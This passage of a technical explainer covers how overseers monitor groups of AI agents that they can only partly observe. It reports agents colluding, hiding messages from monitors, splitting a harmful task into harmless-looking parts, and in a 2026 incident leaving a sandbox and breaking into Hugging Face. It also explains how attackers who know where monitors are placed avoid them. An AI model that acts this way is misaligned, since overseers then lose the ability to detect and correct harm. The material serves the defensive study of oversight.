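# Monitoring groups of AI agents from a partial view: what an overseer can and cannot detect

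## The overseer, the agents and the partial view

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads its task, picks an action, gets the result and picks again, until it finishes or somebody stops it. Most actions are tool calls, requests to other software to do things like search a folder, run code, send an email or place an order. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as four parts: the model, the tools it may call, a memory, and a rule that selects the next action based on everything the agent has observed so far. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together. They send each other messages, read and write the same files, and in many systems take instructions from an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work.

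The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for noticing and stopping harmful behaviour by the agents, such as a bank's risk department or an AI developer's safety team. Overseers use a monitor, a procedure that turns what it observes into a score or an alarm. The monitor is often a language model itself. Checking the agents one at a time may not be enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a list of research the foundation wants to fund, treats collusion and cascading failures as properties of populations of agents, and warns that oversight designed for a single agent may not work for groups. The problem has been pressing since July 2026, when, according to a later report by the evaluation organisation METR, agents in an OpenAI test coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

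### Why the overseer sees only part

Watching everything costs too much. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents, it soon has more data than it can afford to keep and process. Running a second AI over the traffic in real time adds to the cost. Anthropic's filter for model outputs at first raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. The company has since brought that down to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and an expensive one only on the small share that the light check flags. As a result, the expensive check never runs on traffic that the light one lets through.

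More agents produce more traffic. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations and measured coordination overhead, the extra exchange a team needs for a task that one agent does alone. The overhead was 58% for agents that worked in parallel without communicating, 285% for agents under an orchestrator, and 515% for agents that had an orchestrator and also communicated with each other. Ultimately, a human has to review this traffic. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

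Some of the records an overseer needs belong to other organisations. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists what an overseer would want to log: messages between agents, with their times and routing; actions such as bids and tool calls; and every read or write of shared memory. Privacy and access rules restrict this logging when different organisations control the agents. A firm whose purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent can log every message its own agent sends and receives, but it cannot know what the sales agent tells the supplier's other agents.

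The monitor cannot read some channels at all, such as a direct line between two agents or a scratch file that nobody thought to log. Agents can also hide messages in channels that the monitor can read. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one language model hid a message in innocuous text for another to decode, while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 showed no skill at it. These models are old now, so the increase from older to newer models matters more than the exact percentages.

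Sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) and restrictions on tools help, as Srikumar and Nguyen acknowledge. But they argue that restrictions can't replace monitoring, because a restriction only covers the failures that somebody predicted.

### View, hidden state and belief

The usual mathematical model for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI, using the example of a robot lost in an office building. At each moment the robot gets an observation instead of seeing the state of the world directly. The probability of each observation depends on that state and on the robot's last action.

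A hidden state is a fact about the system that the overseer cannot read directly, such as whether two agents are coordinating. The view is the part of the system's activity that reaches the overseer. Formally, it is a function from what happened to what the overseer observes. If the overseer reads one shared channel, the function keeps the messages in that channel and drops everything else, so two different histories can produce the same view. The belief is the probability the overseer assigns to each possible hidden state, given what it has seen.

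Beliefs change by a fixed rule. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the new belief in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

The update carries the old belief $b$ forward with $T$, the probability that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$, and weights the result by $O$, the probability of seeing $o$ in $s'$. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

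Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot that is equally likely to be on any of those three tries to move east, which works nine times in ten; otherwise it moves west. It does not see the goal, so its belief shifts from one third on each of the identical squares to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, from west to east. After a second move east, still not seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, and it has learned this entirely from not seeing the goal. An overseer can likewise learn from an event's absence from a log, provided that the log would probably have shown the event had it happened.

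Unlike the robot, the overseer lacks the complete and correct model of how the world behaves that a POMDP assumes. It has to estimate, for example, how often colluding agents praise the same supplier, and any error in the estimate carries over into its belief. Each agent may also see only part of what is happening. A decentralised extension of the POMDP represents this by giving every agent its own observations, and each acts on those alone. Kim and colleagues note that agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. They cite a figure of 34% for the overlap between agents' pictures of the world after ten interactions. An agent can therefore contribute to a harm without understanding the whole any better than the overseer does.

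The model fits oversight well in that it does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. An overseer who pauses or questions an agent changes the world and gathers information at the same time.

### Three harms that groups do

A coalition is a subset of the agents that act together toward an end the overseer did not approve. Collusion is coordination within a coalition against the interest of the overseer or of the other parties. It can be explicit, when the parties communicate, or tacit, when each just adjusts to what the others do. Hammond and colleagues give an example of tacit collusion from before language-model agents. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Every price was public, but whether the programs had learned to keep prices up was hidden, and the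 evidence that they had is strong but indirect.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among language-model agents, measures how far the agents' actions serve the coalition's objective at the expense of the group's, and uses a language model to judge their conversation. Separate measures make sense because agents can discuss a plot they never carry out, or collude without discussing it. Neither measure removes the problem that Idowu and colleagues consider fundamental, which is that agents with the same training data or architecture may act alike without coordinating.

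Agents can carry out a harmful task without agreeing to do so if someone divides it into parts that look harmless. One agent collects names and job titles from a company's website, another writes a polite notice about a password reset, and a third builds a login page. Each of these is ordinary office work, but together they can be used to steal passwords. The agents may not know this purpose, even though whoever split the task does. Hammond and colleagues warn that several agents might in this way get past safeguards that would stop any one of them. Because no piece is harmful by itself, a monitor that scores each one separately has nothing harmful to detect.

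Errors can also spread between agents unintentionally. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) starts with a single false claim that other agents pick up and reuse. It counts the group as having reached false consensus once the claim's spread stays above a set threshold for several rounds. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such spread to agents treating each other's output as a premise, taking repetition for support, and storing unverified claims for later use. Repeated rewriting can also lose facts. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

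It is harder to establish how much teams increase errors. Kim and colleagues report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in teams without any checking and 4.4 in teams under an orchestrator, but these factors measure the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from records of the runs. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The 17.2 figure also comes from teams whose agents never communicate with one another, so it is better evidence for the value of checking than for contagion between agents.

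### Five agents and a purchase

As an example, five agents advise a firm that has to buy office computers from supplier A or supplier B. Agent 1 compares prices, agent 2 specifications, agent 3 contracts, agent 4 delivery times, and agent 5 the experience of earlier customers. They discuss the purchase for four rounds in a shared channel, where each agent writes one message per round and sees all the earlier ones. Then they vote, and the majority decides. The evidence favours A. The monitor reads the shared channel and the votes. Agents 4 and 5 also have a private channel, which the monitor cannot read.

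The discussion follows the design of the experiments in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), where a hidden subset of a group colludes before a vote between two options. The study also includes innocent groups that resemble colluding ones, in which agents coordinate honestly in a private channel, refuse an instruction to collude, or state a preference openly. Agents 4 and 5 in the purchase may likewise be innocent. They may use their channel to reconcile delivery dates with customers' complaints about late deliveries, which would be good work.

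Suppose the two agents have agreed to push B. Two votes out of five do not win, so they must persuade at least one of the other three through the shared channel. The monitor will read those messages, but they may be the same ones that two honest agents who prefer B would write. Say the overseer initially puts the probability that the pair is colluding at 5%, and then both argue for B in the same round. If that happens in 60% of collusive discussions and 20% of honest ones, the probability rises to about 14%, which might justify a closer look but is too low to support an accusation.

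The other two harms could happen in the same purchase. Agent 5 might misread B's two-year warranty as a five-year one, and the other agents might repeat the error until B wins the vote. Or agent 1 might put A's confidential bid in the shared workspace, as its job requires. If B then asks what price would be competitive, agent 4 might try to help by giving it a range based on the figures there. Each step is routine, but B learns roughly what A bid.

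### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

To judge a monitor, the overseer needs cases with known answers. Suppose the firm tests its monitor on 1,020 purchases, and agents 4 and 5 tried to collude in 20 of them (these counts are invented). The monitor scores each purchase as high, medium or low.

| Monitor's score | Purchases with collusion | Purchases without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 50 |
| Medium | 4 | 150 |
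| Low | 2 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. If only high scores raise an alarm, recall is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If medium scores count as well, recall rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. The second setting catches four more cases of collusion but raises 150 more false alarms.

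AUROC sums up the ranking without choosing a setting. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers like the measure because it does not depend on how rare the harm is, but an overseer should be wary of it for the same reason. The monitor in the table has an AUROC of 0.90, yet 50 of its 64 alarms at the stricter setting are false. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, report values of 0.99 to 1.00 for their best detectors on a task they built to defeat monitors that read the transcript. Those detectors rank the test cases very well, but the number of false alarms a firm would face per real one still depends on the setting it chooses and on how often its agents collude.

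All these figures also depend on what counts as a harmful case. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* distinguishes all attempts at collusion from successful ones, in which every colluder votes for the target. If 12 of the 20 attempts succeeded, and the monitor gave a high score to 11 of those and to 3 of the other 8, its recall would be 70% over attempts (14 of 20) and 92% over successes (11 of 12).

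### What the overseer has to answer

For the firm with five agents and one unreadable channel, the questions come in roughly this order:

1. Which agents, channels and actions does the monitor cover, and where would one more log do the most good?
2. Would collusion between agents 4 and 5 change anything in the shared channel? If it would not, even a perfect reader of that channel can only guess, a limit that Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts into a formula for monitors that read a single record.
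3. Does the harm show only when somebody compares this discussion with another run, such as the same purchase without the private channel?
4. Given what the monitor has seen, how probable is a coalition, and which agents belong to it?
5. Can the numerical states inside the models give away what their messages leave out?
6. At what level of belief should the overseer step in, and against which agents?
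7. If training rewards the agents for what the overseer sees, what will they learn to do out of sight?
8. After a bad purchase, how much of the story can an investigator rebuild from logs with a channel missing?

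## Mapping what is monitored and choosing where to look

An overseer needs an exact description of what reaches a monitor to know what the monitor can miss. "We log our agents" is too vague. The firm that is buying computers logs every message its five agents post in the shared channel, so it could truthfully say this, but it logs nothing from the private channel between agents 4 and 5.

### Six dimensions of a view

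An overseer can describe a view by its agents, its channels, its depth, its time span, the links between records, and how far those records deserve trust. For the firm, the description might look like this:

| Dimension | What to write down | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Which agents the monitor covers | All five; none of the suppliers' agents |
| Channels | Which messages, files and tools it reads | The shared channel and the votes; not the private channel or the shared workspace |
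| Depth | Outputs, actions, chain of thought or activations | Messages and votes only |
| Time span | When the monitor runs and how far back it reads | Once, after the vote; this purchase only |
| Links | What connects the records of different agents | Agent number and round; nothing connects one purchase to the next |
| Trust | Who writes the records and who could change them | The channel's software writes them; the agents cannot edit them |

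Agents and channels need separate rows because the number of channels grows much faster than the number of agents. If every agent can message every other, five agents have 20 one-way channels and fifty agents have 2,450. An overseer who covers every agent may still cover only a small share of the channels between them.

The shallowest level of monitoring covers outputs (the messages an agent sends) and actions (its tool calls and their results). The next level is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Deeper still are activations, the numerical states inside the model, which can sometimes reveal information that the text leaves out. Depth can also vary within one monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how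 the layers divide the work. Activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's activations, screen traffic using little compute. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads further back and can run code to check the evidence. An entry for depth should therefore record both how deep the monitor reads all the time and how deep it reads after finding something suspicious.

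The time span includes the delay before anyone looks. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's reviewing model checks the company's most sensitive traffic at the end of each turn (the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and replying) and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would limit the delay even when a turn lasts for hours.

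Links between messages matter most when a harm consists of several harmless-looking parts, and they are easy to lose by accident. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security moved to sampling long ago, with tools that log, say, one packet of data in a thousand. If the firm similarly reads a random 5% of its agents' messages, the chance that both a question and its answer land in the sample is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If it instead samples 5% of purchases and reads every message in them, it reads about as many messages and keeps the sampled exchanges whole.

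An agent that can write to its own log may falsify it. OpenAI advises developers to keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This prevents later edits, but an agent can still write false entries.

### What 90% coverage means

Coverage is the share of agents, channels or traffic that falls inside the view. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of a large population of agents, and each agent's chance of being outside the view is independent of the others'. For coverage $c$ and a coalition of $k$ agents,

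$$P(\text{at least one member seen}) = 1-(1-c)^k, \qquad P(\text{all members seen}) = c^k.$$

If the monitor sees each member of a group of $k = 4$ agents independently with probability $c = 0.9$, it sees at least one member with probability $1 - 0.1^4 = 0.9999$, but all four with probability $0.9^4 = 0.66$.

| Coverage | At least one of four | All four | All of a coalition of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
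| 75% | 0.996 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 99% | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Which column matters depends on the harm. If any one member's conduct would reveal the plan, 90% coverage is enough. If four agents each do a harmless-looking quarter of the job, the overseer may need all four records to recognise it, and at 90% coverage would miss at least one of them about a third of the time. Seeing all four with probability 0.95 would require coverage of about 98.7%.

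A monitor can also miss harmful conduct in an agent it sees. If it recognises such conduct in 70% of the members it sees, each member has a 63% chance of triggering an alarm, and the probability that all four do so falls to 0.16. The probability that at least one does is 0.98. Both probabilities again assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but four agents that run the same model and word their messages alike may well all go undetected together.

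The assumption that the gaps are independent is even more doubtful. Gaps in a log usually have a cause, such as an old interface that nobody connected or a test environment that somebody exempted. Suppose the missing 10% of agents all communicate by one unlogged route, and coalitions form among agents on the same route because those are the agents that can talk to each other. A coalition is then either entirely visible or entirely hidden. Coverage is still 90%, and the monitor sees all four members with probability 0.90, which is better than under independence. But it sees none of them with probability 0.10, a thousand times the 0.0001 under independence.

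Even slight correlation does most of this damage. If one coalition in twenty forms on a single route and the rest scatter independently, the probability of seeing nobody is $0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.005$, about fifty times the independent figure. And if agents can find out which route is unlogged and move to it, the overseer can't use its 90% coverage to estimate its chance of seeing them. A coverage figure should therefore come with a list of what is missing and why, because a monitor that misses 10% at random is very different from one that misses everything that runs in the test cluster.

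### Coverage in deployed systems

OpenAI had a gap of the second kind in July 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the company's October post, the Hugging Face incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so those monitors covered none of the agents. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that switching the monitors on would have helped. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle an attack that nobody has seen before, because OpenAI ran the replay itself on an incident it had already studied.

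*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through one OpenAI interface, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring under the system as it stood in July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives the figure for Codex, the company's coding agent, as 99.2%.

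OpenAI has since widened its coverage, which its own accounts describe by category. For models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors every evaluation, every environment with tools and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to Diario TI. It also monitors most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that monitoring of frontier models covered "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. After July, an outsider would mainly want to know whether any whole category is missing, and cannot tell from the word "most".

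People cover less than monitoring software does. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can notify someone at any hour. For other traffic, people respond during working hours, and OpenAI has switched these notifications off for internal Codex traffic. An overseer mapping what is monitored should also record when people respond, since an alert raised on Friday evening may go unread until Monday.

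Two features of OpenAI's system help to estimate what it misses. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the activation probes and go straight to the reviewing model. The probes let most other traffic through, but a random 5% of what they let through goes to the reviewer anyway. If the reviewer examines 10,000 out of 200,000 such records and finds nothing wrong, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are bad. Some 60 of the 200,000 could still be bad, and the estimate counts only what the reviewer can recognise. The sample is also a weak way to catch any particular agent. If a group leaves one unflagged record, there is a 5% chance that the reviewer will examine it. The group would have to leave 45 separate records for the chance that the reviewer examines at least one to reach 90%.

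Employee reports provide the other check. According to IT Brief UK, an earlier version of the system ran for five months over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's steps. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because employees report what they happen to notice and would probably also miss two agents coordinating quietly in a scratch file.

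Srikumar and Nguyen note that Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June for monitoring its own agents that write code and act on internal systems. They complain that most companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk, and they want heavy monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications and light monitoring for one that summarises meetings. That advice helps a company choose between deployments, but the overseer still has to choose between channels within each deployment.

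### Ranking channels by the damage that false content would do

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks the channels of a multi-agent system by how much harm false content would do if it entered there. The method uses a diagram of which agents can send messages to which, along with some ordinary tasks with known answers. It requires no record of past attacks.

Each channel gets eight measurements, six of them from the diagram. A channel scores higher if many of the shortest routes between agents run through it, if there is no short detour around it, and if there is no detour at all. It scores lower if its sender and receiver have many other connections, because a well-connected agent can compare what it hears. The other two come from running the tasks. Li and colleagues remove the channel and measure how far accuracy drops, then restore it with uninformative filler in place of its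 messages and measure the drop again.

The measurements have different units, so the method converts each one into a rank $\tilde r_f$ between 0 and 1 among the channels of that system, with 1 the riskiest. (One of the eight, whether a detour exists at all, simply stays 0 or 1.) A channel's score is the plain average:

$$\text{MESA}(e) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{f=1}^{8} \tilde r_f(e).$$

Li and colleagues also tried fitting the weights to data from attacks. On systems outside the training data, the fitted weights did slightly worse than equal ones.

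To test the ranking, they took one channel at a time and had a language model rewrite its messages into plausible falsehoods. An attack succeeded if the group then failed a task it had previously got right. The main setting was a customer-service team of five roles deciding on refunds, exchanges and repairs. One agent could read the customer's records, another the company's policy, and so on. The most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

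| How the overseer picks channels | Successful attacks covered, at 10% of channels | At 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| By the wiring diagram alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| By the full ranking | 33.9% | 42.9% |

A ranking that used the attack results themselves would have covered 39.6% at the smaller budget, and the method achieves most of that coverage without them. Using the diagram alone is only slightly better than choosing at random. Nearly all the gain comes from removing and blanking channels on ordinary tasks, which requires 800 extra runs for 20 tasks and 20 channels. The budgets are also coarser than the percentages suggest. Most of these networks have between 4 and 14 channels, and an overseer can only monitor whole channels, so "10%" usually means one channel. That is probably why random choice covers more than 10%.

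An attack that passes through a monitored channel can still succeed. Li and colleagues placed a detector on the selected channels that checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports the claims in a message, and replaces the message if not. It prevented 32.2% of attacks when placed on the top fifth of channels, against 14.0% on randomly chosen ones. Placing it on every channel prevented only 34.0% and reduced accuracy on honest tasks to 90.9%, compared with 93.3% for the top fifth. Monitoring the top fifth was therefore almost as effective as monitoring every channel, but about two thirds of attacks still succeeded either way. An overseer in that position would benefit more from improving the detector than from monitoring more channels.

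The ranking also matters less where agents share information. False content on a single channel changed the outcome in about 35% of customer-service tasks when the agents were connected in a chain, but in 10% when each could talk to all the others. In debates between identical agents that had all read the same question, it changed the outcome about 7% of the time on average. Some dangerous channels are also hard for outsiders to reach. When Li and colleagues restricted attackers to channels that an outsider could plausibly influence, monitoring the top-ranked ones cut the rate of successful attacks from 16.3% to 10.4% in a network with one central agent, but made little or no difference in several other networks.

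Only agent 3 has read the contracts and only agent 5 has talked to earlier customers, so the stakes may be higher than they seem from the fact that everyone reads the shared channel. To apply the method, the firm could rerun, say, twenty old purchases with each agent's messages blanked in turn. If blanking agent 3's messages changes the decision in six of them and blanking agent 4's changes it in one, agent 3's claims deserve the closer check.

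The private channel is a bigger problem. MESA ranks channels that the operator has declared and that last from one run to the next. If agents 4 and 5 set up their own channel, it does not appear in the diagram and gets no score. MESA would rank even a declared private channel by how false content in it affects the decision. An overseer worried about collusion, or about supplier A's bid leaking to supplier B, needs to rank channels by a different harm.

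### Choosing several monitors together

Choosing channels by rank alone ignores overlap. A false claim often travels from one channel to the next, so monitors on neighbouring channels may both catch it. A greedy procedure avoids much of this waste by placing each new monitor where it adds the most coverage to those already placed, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the firm has rehearsed ten incidents and can add only two more logs. A log of the private channel would reveal incidents 1 to 5, a log of tool calls 6 to 10, and a log of the shared workspace 3 to 8. Greedy selection starts with the workspace log because it reveals six incidents, the most of any single log. Adding either of the other logs reveals two more, for a total of eight. The best pair, the private channel and tool calls, would reveal all ten.

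Greedy selection can't do much worse than this. Let $\text{OPT}$ be what the best $k$ monitors cover, and $C$ what the greedy procedure has covered so far. Adding all $k$ of the best monitors would raise coverage by at least $\text{OPT} - C$, so at least one of them adds $(\text{OPT} - C)/k$ or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps

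$$\text{OPT} - C \le \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\text{OPT} \le \frac{1}{e}\,\text{OPT} \approx 0.37\,\text{OPT}.$$

The greedy procedure covers at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best choice with the same budget would cover. With two monitors, the guarantee is 75%. For example, if the best two logs would reveal four in ten incidents, the two logs chosen by the greedy procedure would reveal at least three in ten.

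The proof relies on diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a monitor never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. This holds when counting incidents that a single log can reveal, but not when counting harms that can be seen only by combining logs. If the firm needs both the workspace log and the private channel to see that A's bid leaked, either log alone reveals nothing, and adding the other reveals the leak. A greedy procedure that starts with no logs therefore has no basis for picking either. Offering such logs as a bundle with a single price fixes this, but only for combinations that someone has already identified.

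### Schedules against an opponent who knows the placement

Everything so far assumes that the attacker doesn't respond to the monitors. Li and colleagues tested attackers who do, using three sparse networks and two models. The defender could protect two channels and the attacker could corrupt three. An attacker who knew the ranking and targeted the top channels hit the protected ones and succeeded 9.2% of the time. An attacker who also knew which channels were protected avoided them and succeeded 58.3% of the time.

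The defender can respond by changing which channels it monitors. When it drew two channels at random from the top four before each run, the informed attacker's success rate fell to 47.8%, while the other attacker's rose slightly to 12.8%. Drawing from all the channels gave 55.0% for the informed attacker and 14.7% for the other. The gain is real but modest, and with only six combinations of network and model, a difference of a few points could be noise. An attacker who corrupts three channels will often succeed against a defender who guards two, however the defender chooses them.

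Game theory can help the firm decide how to randomise. Suppose the firm can read one of two channels each day, and reading a channel always catches collusion on it. Undetected collusion would cost the firm €30,000 on the first channel and €10,000 on the second. If the firm always reads the first, colluders who know this use the second and cost it €10,000. If it tosses a coin, they use the first and cost it €15,000 on average, which is worse than not randomising. The firm does best by reading the first channel with a probability of 75% each day and the second otherwise. Its expected loss is then €7,500 whichever channel the colluders use, even if they know the odds.

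Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, solve a larger version, with cameras that can point in several directions and an intruder who picks a path through a building. If camera $q$ detects an intruder with probability $p_q$ at each place it covers, and covers $V_q$ places on the path, the intruder escapes with probability

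$$p_{\text{miss}} = \prod_q (1-p_q)^{V_q}.$$

If one camera covers two places on the intruder's path with a 50% chance of detection at each, and another covers one place with a 40% chance, the intruder gets through undetected $0.5^2 \times 0.6 = 15\%$ of the time. Ten cameras with four directions each have over a million joint settings, too many to list in practice, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it aims each camera separately against the intruder's current mix of paths, then updates that mix in response. The averages over many rounds approach an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan. The defender draws the setting for each day or hour from the equilibrium odds.

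Scheduling also affects where the cameras should go, because a location's usefulness depends on the schedules it allows. Bhargav and colleagues therefore rate a placement by the value of the resulting game. They prove that this value has approximately diminishing returns and use that result to derive a guarantee for greedy placement.

Channels between agents form a network like rooms in a building, so the approach should carry over if applied with care. The game averages the logarithm of the escape probability, which can make a schedule look better than it is. If an intruder escapes 1% of the time on half the days and every time on the other half, the true average is about 50%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 10%. The formula also assumes that the cameras err independently, which is doubtful for monitors that run the same language model. Finally, the defender needs a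 list of the possible paths, and some are hard to anticipate. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a package manager, a tool for distributing software, as a message board, which few overseers would have listed.

### When the logs belong to several organisations

Better placement helps only with channels the overseer can monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen note that even a bank willing to pay for complete logs could not assemble them, because the data is held by different companies that do not share it. The model provider may hold the model's reasoning, the bank holds the client's file, and a credit agency holds the record of what the agent looked up. Even if each of them fully monitors its own part, nobody sees all the parts together.

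OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers covers only part of their activity. Diario TI reports that one version of its system monitors tool use by models above the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It covers tool requests made through the Responses API but not those made through Chat Completions, another programming interface. OpenAI has committed to retaining no data from some customers, which can limit the context the monitor gets. The system can pause a conversation and send alerts to business customers' own software, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Much of the follow-up therefore falls to the customer, who knows what the agent was supposed to do but may not be able to see what it does elsewhere.

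Even organisations that agree to share their records may be unable to match them. Suppose supplier B's log shows one of its agents receiving a price range at 10:02, and the buying firm's log shows agent 4 sending messages at about that time. If the firm's agents send 200 messages a minute, about 200 messages could be the match based on time alone. If both sides recorded the same transaction number, they could identify the right one.

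Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agents' records, which would state at least which model ran, which tools it used and which data it read. They want the format to include privacy rules from the start, covering what goes into the log, who may read it and for how long. They expect agreement across the industry to take time. Some useful sharing could start sooner. For example, two firms could compare the number of messages that passed between their agents each day without disclosing the content. If one firm counts 40 sent and the other counts 38 received, something is wrong with a log or a channel.

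A shared format works better if an agent carries the same identifier wherever it acts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers agent identity, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. It is still developing its guidance, and any standards would be voluntary. eWeek recommends that each agent have a named owner, limited permissions and credentials that the owner can revoke quickly.

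With such identifiers, the firm could tell that the agent talking to agent 4 on Monday is the same one that talked to agent 5 on Tuesday, and whom to contact about it. The identifiers would not be enough to recognise a coalition, because one owner can register two agents under different names, and an agent may start helpers that have no identifier.

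## Testing whether a harm leaves a trace in the view

Before paying for more logs or asking a supplier to share its records, an overseer can check whether the harm it fears would change anything in the records it already has. If it wouldn't, a better monitor on the same records can't help, and the money is better spent on a different view. If the harm would change the records slightly, the size of the change limits how well any monitor can detect it from them.

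### Two histories with the same observation

Suppose that agents 4 and 5 use their private channel to collude for supplier B in one history, and to reach an honest conclusion that B is better in another. If they post the same messages in the shared channel and the votes are also the same, the firm's monitor gets the same input in both histories.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, give a short proof that no monitor can be right about both. Call a monitor sound if it raises an alarm only when there is harm, and complete if it raises an alarm whenever there is harm. Let $X^+$ be a harmful history and $X^-$ a harmless one, and let the view $v$ give the same observation for each, so that $v(X^+) = v(X^-)$. The monitor $M$ works only from the observation, so its output is some function $m$ of $v(X)$, and

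$$M(X^+) = m(v(X^+)) = m(v(X^-)) = M(X^-).$$

If this common output is an alarm, the monitor raises a false alarm on $X^-$, so it is not sound. If it is not an alarm, the monitor misses $X^+$, so it is not complete.

Randomizing the alarm doesn't help. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability $a$ on this observation, completeness requires $a = 1$ and soundness requires $a = 0$. For any $a$, the probabilities of missing the harmful history and of raising a false alarm on the harmless one add up to 1.

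Zhang and colleagues study cooperative agents with no hidden aims. They use the proof to show that a diagram showing only which actions fed into which can't establish whether a group's work rests on valid evidence, because sound and unsound work can produce the same diagram. The proof doesn't depend on the agents' motives, so it also covers collusion.

One matching pair rules out a perfect monitor, but the proof does not establish how common such pairs are. A monitor could judge 999 purchases in 1,000 correctly and still be neither sound nor complete. The result also depends on which histories are possible. If the firm closes the private channel and the agents have no other way to agree in secret, the harmful history becomes impossible and the pair no longer exists. The proof applies only to facts about a single history, so harms that consist of a difference between two runs need another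 kind of test.

An overseer can apply this test on paper by writing down a harmful history and looking for a harmless one that gives the same view. In the leak of supplier A's bid, agent 4 sends B a price range outside the shared channel, and B lowers its offer. A matching harmless history is easy to find, because B might have lowered its offer anyway. For the mistaken warranty, the matching history is one in which B really did offer five years, so the same messages are true. A log of what agent 4 sends to suppliers would distinguish the first pair of histories, and B's written offer would distinguish the second. Neither record would reveal what agents 4 and 5 agreed in private.

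### Faults that show up later

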